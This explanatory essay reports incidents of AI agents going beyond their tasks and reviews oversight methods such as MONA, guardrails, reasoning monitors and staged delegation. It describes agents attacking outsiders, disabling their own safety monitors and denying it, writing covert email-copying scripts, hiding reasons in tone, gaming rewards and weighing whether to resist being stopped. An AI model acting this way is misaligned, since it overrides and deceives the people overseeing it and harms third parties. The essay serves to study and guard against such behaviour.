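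The set-up partly explains this behaviour. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told. But agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so AISI concluded that the errors didn't fully explain the behaviour.

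When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It kept changing its method when something blocked it, which is a sign of goal-directedness, but everything it did served the task it had been given. AISI attributes the deception to the agent's persistence with that task.

AISI couldn't determine when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. A better world model might have stopped it if it mistook them for part of the exercise, but wouldn't have helped if it knew they were real. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

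In October, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately used a faulty set-up, asking agents for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist and repeatedly telling them never to give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian account based on reporting by BleepingComputer, describes how about 40 agents then began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation that runs FrontierMath, for confidential information. Some posed as Epoch AI staff. When the researchers substituted a local copy of the site, some agents noticed and went back to the real one.

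Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this. If the account is accurate, an order to persist with an impossible task was enough to produce the behaviour, even without a lasting goal. The account also suggests that agents can sometimes tell a real target from an imitation and choose the real one.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had also fallen short in how it told users what it had done.

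According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the same model had improved by becoming less likely to give up when a task became hard. The two changes may be connected. If training rewards an agent for finishing difficult tasks and doesn't reliably detect when it oversteps its authority, it will reward both persistence and overstepping. But the evidence is a comparison between two models, and OpenAI hasn't shown that one change caused the other.

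The test results don't show what GPT-6.1 Astra was pursuing, if it was pursuing anything beyond the task. An inaccurate report of its work could be an attempt to hide a violation, a way to get a better score, or a failure to keep track of what it had done. The evidence of a lasting goal is weaker here than in the July attack, where investigators could at least read the agents' reasoning.

More capable models don't always overstep more. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from pre-training data to how answers are graded during reinforcement learning. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and a later incident complicates it.

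### Findings since September

CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two internal coding jobs in October. A researcher had told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to send messages in the workplace chat, and the agent took this as permission to switch off safety alerts. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the user it hadn't. OpenAI said it couldn't yet tell whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring.

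On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times, which quotes the company, OpenAI suspects but is not certain that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are hidden instructions in the material a model reads. If so, this may be goal misgeneralisation, since training meant to protect users led to behaviour that could harm them.

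Published incidents are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six reports under OpenAI's new disclosure policy. Nine days later, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that AI companies and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Outsiders can't tell which cause is most common until the companies publish how many of these involved faulty instructions, pursuit of a score or something else.

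### The case that the danger is smaller

One argument is that present systems' goals are shallow and tied to the task at hand. One of the investigators of the July attack called it a major warning shot in a personal account published by Planned Obsolescence. A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. This explanation fits most of the evidence from July.

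An agent with a shallow goal can still do a lot of damage. It made little difference to Hugging Face whether the agents had any goal beyond a passing score. The distinction matters more to developers, because it affects what they should expect next. They can make progress by repairing impossible tasks and closing scoring loopholes if the agents' goals end with the task, but better tasks won't remove a goal that carries over from one task to the next.

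Another argument is that better world models make AI safer, because an agent that foresees harm can avoid it. In the stopping example, suppose that preventing the stop also has a 20% chance of crashing a customer's system, and that the agent values a crash at −1. If its world model misses this risk, the agent values the plan at 0.95. If the model includes the risk, the value falls to 0.75, which is less than the 0.80 it gets from complying.

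The argument works only if the agent gives the harm enough weight. If the agent valued the harm at −0.5, the same accurate forecast would give the plan a value of 0.85, and the agent would go ahead. The July agents recognised that their attack was unethical, but most carried it out anyway. A more accurate forecast can also give an agent a reason to resist its supervisor. An agent that wrongly puts its chance of being stopped at 2% has no reason to prevent it, whereas one that correctly predicts 20% does. A better world model would probably reduce accidents that the agent already has a reason to avoid, but do much less to prevent harm to things it doesn't value.

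Critics also dispute the assumptions behind predictions that AI will seek power. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent can usually pursue its goal better if nobody switches it off, but whether trying to prevent a stop helps the agent depends on how likely the attempt is to fail. Suppose the supervisor cancels the task whenever an attempt fails. With a 30% chance of failure, trying to prevent the stop is worth only 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, so the agent does better by complying. In this example, trying is better only when the chance of failure is below 15%.

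The argument also assumes that the agent plans far enough ahead and that being stopped would keep it from reaching its goal. An agent whose goal is to finish a task only if its supervisor still wants it finished has no reason to prevent a stop. Present training doesn't guarantee any particular goal, and tests in 2025 found that most language models didn't make full use of their abilities on a simple building task. These are good reasons to doubt that every capable agent will seek power, but they are less reassuring about the future, because more capable agents will probably plan further ahead and fail less often when they try to avoid being stopped.

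### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Researchers could repeat a setting that produced violations and change one feature at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

| Change | Faulty set-up | Narrow pursuit of the score | Lasting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make every task solvable and state the limits clearly | Violations almost stop | They continue where cheating is easier than the task | They continue if they serve the goal |
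| Remove the score but leave the faulty task and instructions | They continue | They mostly stop | They continue |
| Give the agents unrelated tasks with sound instructions | They almost stop | The aim changes with the task | The same aim reappears |

AISI's runs provide a weak version of the first test, since violations occurred even when the agent had the instructions it needed. A careful version would need many runs of the same model and a way to handle agents that recognise a test or suspect that someone is scoring them.

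Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans paired evaluations for the agents that disabled their monitors. One possible pair would give an agent the same coding job with either a safety monitor or an ordinary logging tool that gets in the way just as much. If the agent removed the monitor in 30 of 100 attempts and the logging tool in 28 of 100, it would probably be removing whatever is inconvenient. If it removed the logging tool in only 5, that would be strong evidence that it tends to evade monitoring.

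OpenAI also plans to restart agents many times from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and to examine the models' internal activity. If the monitor disappears in 1 run out of 100, researchers need a different explanation than if it disappears in 90. The internal activity could help explain why the agent denied removing its monitor, if researchers can find out whether it represented the monitor as gone when it answered.

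Researchers also need access to the training history. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to determine after an incident, among other things, whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. The narrow explanation would gain support if developers found that agents had repeatedly earned rewards by tampering with scorers, and that retraining without those rewards ended the tampering.

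Seeing an agent give up points on several unrelated tasks to advance the same aim would be much stronger evidence of a lasting goal. The July agents that risked their own results for the group come closest, but some of them believed they had already lost their chance to pass. Researchers could offer the same choice to agents that still expected to pass, and measure how much of their chance of passing they would give up for the group.

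## How people can oversee systems that plan

Supervisors would rather prevent an agent from overstepping than investigate afterwards why it did. They can check a planning system's goal, its world model, its plan, each action and the result. Suppose a company uses an agent to order packaging, with the goal of keeping enough in stock at the lowest cost. The table shows what its supervisor could inspect.

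| Point | System with an explicit world model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The formula that scores predicted outcomes | The written instructions, but not any goal it picked up in training |
| World model | Its prediction for any proposed order | Its answers to questions about an order, which may differ from what guides its choices |
| Plan | The chosen sequence of orders and the predicted stock levels | Its written reasoning, which may leave things out |
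| Action | The order, before it reaches the supplier | The same |
| Result | Deliveries and costs, compared with the prediction | Deliveries and costs, compared with any forecast it wrote down |

People can test an explicit world model more easily than they can read it. A JEPA's predictions are long lists of numbers, so a supervisor needs another program to turn them into stock levels. For both kinds of system, the order and the delivery are easiest to check, but by then it may be too late to prevent the harm.

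### Guardrails on the search for a plan

LeCun wants to build safety into the planner's search. His 2022 position paper gives the agent a set of fixed costs that training can't change, and he has since called such terms guardrails. In a simple version, the planner looks for the actions that

minimise C(s_T), subject to g(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t

Here C is the cost of the predicted final state s_T, and g is positive whenever a predicted state breaks a rule. For the packaging agent, g could be the predicted chance of running out of boxes minus 5%. The planner would then reject any plan that put this chance above 5%, however low its cost. By contrast, a language model trained to refuse harmful requests only tends to refuse them, and a cleverly worded prompt may still get it to comply.

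But the guardrail applies to predicted states, so it fails if the prediction is wrong. Suppose a cheap supplier is slow when it is busy. Staff have used it only in quiet months, when 2% of its deliveries arrived late enough to empty the warehouse. In December the figure would be 20%. A world model trained on those records, with the month left out, will predict 2% for December too, so the order will pass the guardrail and the planner will place it.

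The rule can also be wrong. If the company counts a shortage only when a customer orders something it can't ship, the agent can meet the 5% limit by marking products as unavailable. A correct forecast won't prevent this, because the rule allows the plan. A planner that compares thousands of plans is more likely to find such gaps than one that compares a few, as with the guardrail on a Scientist AI.

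V-JEPA 2's experiments with robot arms don't test this proposal, because the planner scored actions by how close their predicted results came to the goal, with no penalty for harm. A fair test would give a planner rules to follow in conditions missing from its training data, then count how often the real outcomes broke those rules.

### Recovering the agent's world model

Supervisors could correct the December mistake if they knew what the agent expected. The theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests that they could infer the probabilities behind the agent's choices from how it chooses between long goals. This method needs only those choices, whereas probes need access to the network's internal activity, so an outside supervisor could use it on a model whose developer keeps the parameters secret.

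Richens and colleagues see this procedure as a way to supervise agents in fields that people can't yet model well. If the agent acts consistently on mistaken beliefs, the procedure recovers those beliefs instead of the true probabilities. That may be even more useful to a supervisor, who could see that the agent expects only 2% of December deliveries to cause a shortage.

The guarantee covers only simple settings, and the published test had 20 states. A warehouse with 50 products, each either in stock or sold out, has more than 10¹⁵ states. Richens and colleagues leave methods for this scale to future work. The procedure can also miss rare events, such as a supplier's bankruptcy.

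The method may also underestimate what an agent knows. An agent that plans badly can make poor choices even with a good world model, and Richens and colleagues note that a probe might then find knowledge that those choices don't show. The method also depends on the agent actually pursuing the test goals. An agent that recognised these goals as supervision and had a reason to mislead could choose differently.

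### Training on approval instead of outcomes

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow. An agent can therefore learn to prepare a later reward by steps that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove that credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

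immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must give it without seeing what the action leads to. An agent trained this way can still take steps that pay off months later, provided that the overseer could see their value in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues use the causal influence diagrams described earlier to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

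Researchers tested MONA in three settings. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose correct tests earn 0.1 whether they are thorough or trivial, and the program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training compares total rewards of 0.7 and 1.1, so it favours trivial tests. When MONA trains the test-writing step, it compares only the rewards for that step, which are both 0.1, so trivial tests gain no advantage.

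In ten training runs of each method on 649 problems, ordinary training led to higher scores than MONA on the model's own tests but worse programs, as measured by separate tests that the model hadn't written. The model was already too good at these problems for training to improve it, so Farquhar and colleagues had told it to act as a bad programmer. The size of MONA's gain may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

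The second setting tested whether an agent would hide its reasoning. The agent had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In this artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses did so only 70% of the time.

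In five runs of each method, the monitor's penalties averaged less than 0.002 out of 1 for both kinds of agent. But the agents from ordinary training scored higher than was possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. They had learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA agents came close to the best score possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the scores of the ordinarily trained agents fell sharply, while those of the MONA agents barely changed.

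In the third setting, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and earn twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and adds a version in which a trained program supplies the approval.

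| Behaviour | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Does the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The middle column shows a best case for MONA, because the researchers calculated the approval from an agent that already did the task correctly. Few real overseers have such an agent. The last column shows the best of Heath's own short trials, which were mostly single runs. That trial used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that fails most of the time has little opportunity to cheat, so the zero in that column is weak evidence of safety.

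MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA can still improve on people. They prove that if approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. But they don't recommend MONA for present systems, where they think closer monitoring is enough.

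Approval can also fail if companies base it on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and its result served as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. The packaging company would have the same problem if it approved orders according to how well the boxes later sold. To avoid this, it would have to judge each order on the reasons available at the time, which is slower and wastes some of what it learns from sales.

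MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for an overseer to judge, but this creates more steps and therefore more work for the overseer.

### Simulating an action before allowing it

A supervisor who can't judge an order by reading it could use a simulator to predict the result. As described earlier, when Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout in an online shop before buying, the gains for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were small. The table shows the success rates of four other models by the maximum number of checks.

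| Agent | No checks | 2 checks | 10 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

Every agent did better with checks, but even the best of these four failed more than 60% of the time. The experiment measured only whether the agent bought the right product, so it doesn't show whether the simulator could detect harm. A purchase can satisfy the customer and still break a company rule that the simulator was never given.

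False alarms are another problem. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposed orders would do harm, and a simulator blocks 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It stops 16 harmful orders and 49 good ones, so about three out of four blocked orders were fine. Staff who keep seeing good orders blocked may start to override the simulator, even when it is right.

Song and Cai showed that a model trained on old records can be wrong about the effects of an agent's own actions. If the agent and the simulator used to check its plans learned from the same records, they may share the mistake, and the simulator will fail to flag the actions that most need to be stopped. A company can reduce this risk by training the simulator partly on data from randomised trials and by comparing its forecasts with the results of each approved action.

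### How much written reasoning reveals

Language-model agents usually write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. This is the closest thing they have to a readable plan, and investigators of the July attack relied on it to work out the agents' goals. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper describing the monitoring of this reasoning as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

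Monitoring a model's reasoning has since become less reliable in at least one leading model. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model in September 2026 and quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow its reasoning. Even when monitors could read the full record, they did significantly worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

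OpenAI's safety overview concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, so it is stronger evidence of an ability than of a tendency. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found that Astra oversteps less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. That finding is more reassuring where OpenAI can confirm it from the agent's actions without relying on what the agent wrote.

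The loan experiment shows that written reasoning can become misleading even without a penalty for stating the real reason. In one version, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, yet the model still left nationality out and conveyed it covertly. They think the model probably tended not to mention nationality even before this training. Farquhar and colleagues still warn against training with a weak monitor, which they compare to a weak antibiotic that leaves resistant bacteria behind. They advise against combining such a monitor with rewards for the final outcome unless developers can accept some hidden reasoning.

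Changes in design could make models' reasoning even harder to read. Astra uses looped transformers, which can run the same layers of the network several times before writing a token, so the model does more of its computation without putting it into words. The safety experts Fortune (2026) spoke to worried that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning, though they didn't necessarily blame it for the decline in Astra's readability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

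For now, a supervisor can treat an alarming chain of thought as a good reason to stop an agent, but a harmless-looking one is not enough reason to let the agent place a large order.

### Outside evaluators

A developer that checks its own agents has a commercial interest in the result. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

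The value of these promises depends on what evaluators can see and publish. Anthropic had METR remove some evidence from its public report, and the investigators of the July attack had only six days at OpenAI. Customers can't examine the rewards used in training, but an evaluator who works inside a company for months could do so before an incident.

Access to a random sample of an agent's runs would also help evaluators. If 1% of runs contain a violation, an evaluator who reads 100 random runs has a 63% chance of seeing at least one violation, and one who reads 300 has a 95% chance. These figures don't apply if the company picks the runs.

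### Four stages of delegation

Because any of these checks can fail, a company can limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do alone. How much to allow depends on how easily the company can reverse a mistake, how much the mistake would cost, and how reliable the agent has been, including when conditions changed. The packaging company might divide its orders as follows.

| Stage | When it fits | Packaging example |
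|---|---|---|
| Advice | Mistakes are very costly or hard to reverse, and there are too few cases to measure reliability | Choosing the only supplier for the coming year |
| Action with approval | Mistakes are costly, but a person can spot most of them beforehand | Custom-printed boxes, which the supplier won't take back |
| Action within limits | One mistake is affordable, but many would not be | Tape and labels, which the supplier takes back for a 20% fee |
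| Action with later review | Mistakes are cheap to reverse, and the agent has also been reliable in changed conditions | Plain boxes, which the supplier collects for $100 |

The company starts by using the agent only for advice. Its buyers write down their own choice before seeing the agent's. For ordinary orders, a coin toss decides which choice to follow, so the company can compare the results fairly.

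Suppose the agent places 300 orders without a serious error. If the orders are independent, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 1%. But the trial may not have included a supply disruption. If a port then closes and the next 20 orders are also free of serious errors, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate in those conditions is below 14%. A cautious company would plan for these upper limits.

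Now suppose approval costs $5 of a buyer's time per order and catches 90% of errors. The table shows the average cost per order, including the buyer's time.

| Order | Cost of an error | Normal, no approval | Normal, with approval | Disruption, no approval | Disruption, with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain boxes | $100 | $1 | $5.10 | $14 | $6.40 |
| Tape and labels | $400 | $4 | $5.40 | $56 | $10.60 |
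| Custom-printed boxes | $8,000 | $80 | $13 | $1,120 | $117 |

In normal conditions, approval is worth requiring only for orders of custom-printed boxes. The agent can order plain boxes without approval, while a buyer reviews a random sample of those orders each week and returns any boxes ordered by mistake.

Orders for tape and labels need limits too, because the $400 return fee is for a single wrong order of $2,000. A limit of $2,000 per order wouldn't stop the agent from placing 20 such orders, so the company also needs a weekly limit. A limit of $10,000 a week would keep return fees to at most $2,000 a week. The purchasing software should enforce both limits, and the agent should have no way to change them, because OpenAI's agents have switched off their own monitors.

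When a port closes or delivery times jump, approval becomes the cheaper option for all three kinds of order, so the software should send them all to a buyer. For plain boxes, approval stops being worthwhile once the software's error rate is below about 5.6%. The company could be 95% confident of that after 53 orders in a row without an error during the disruption.
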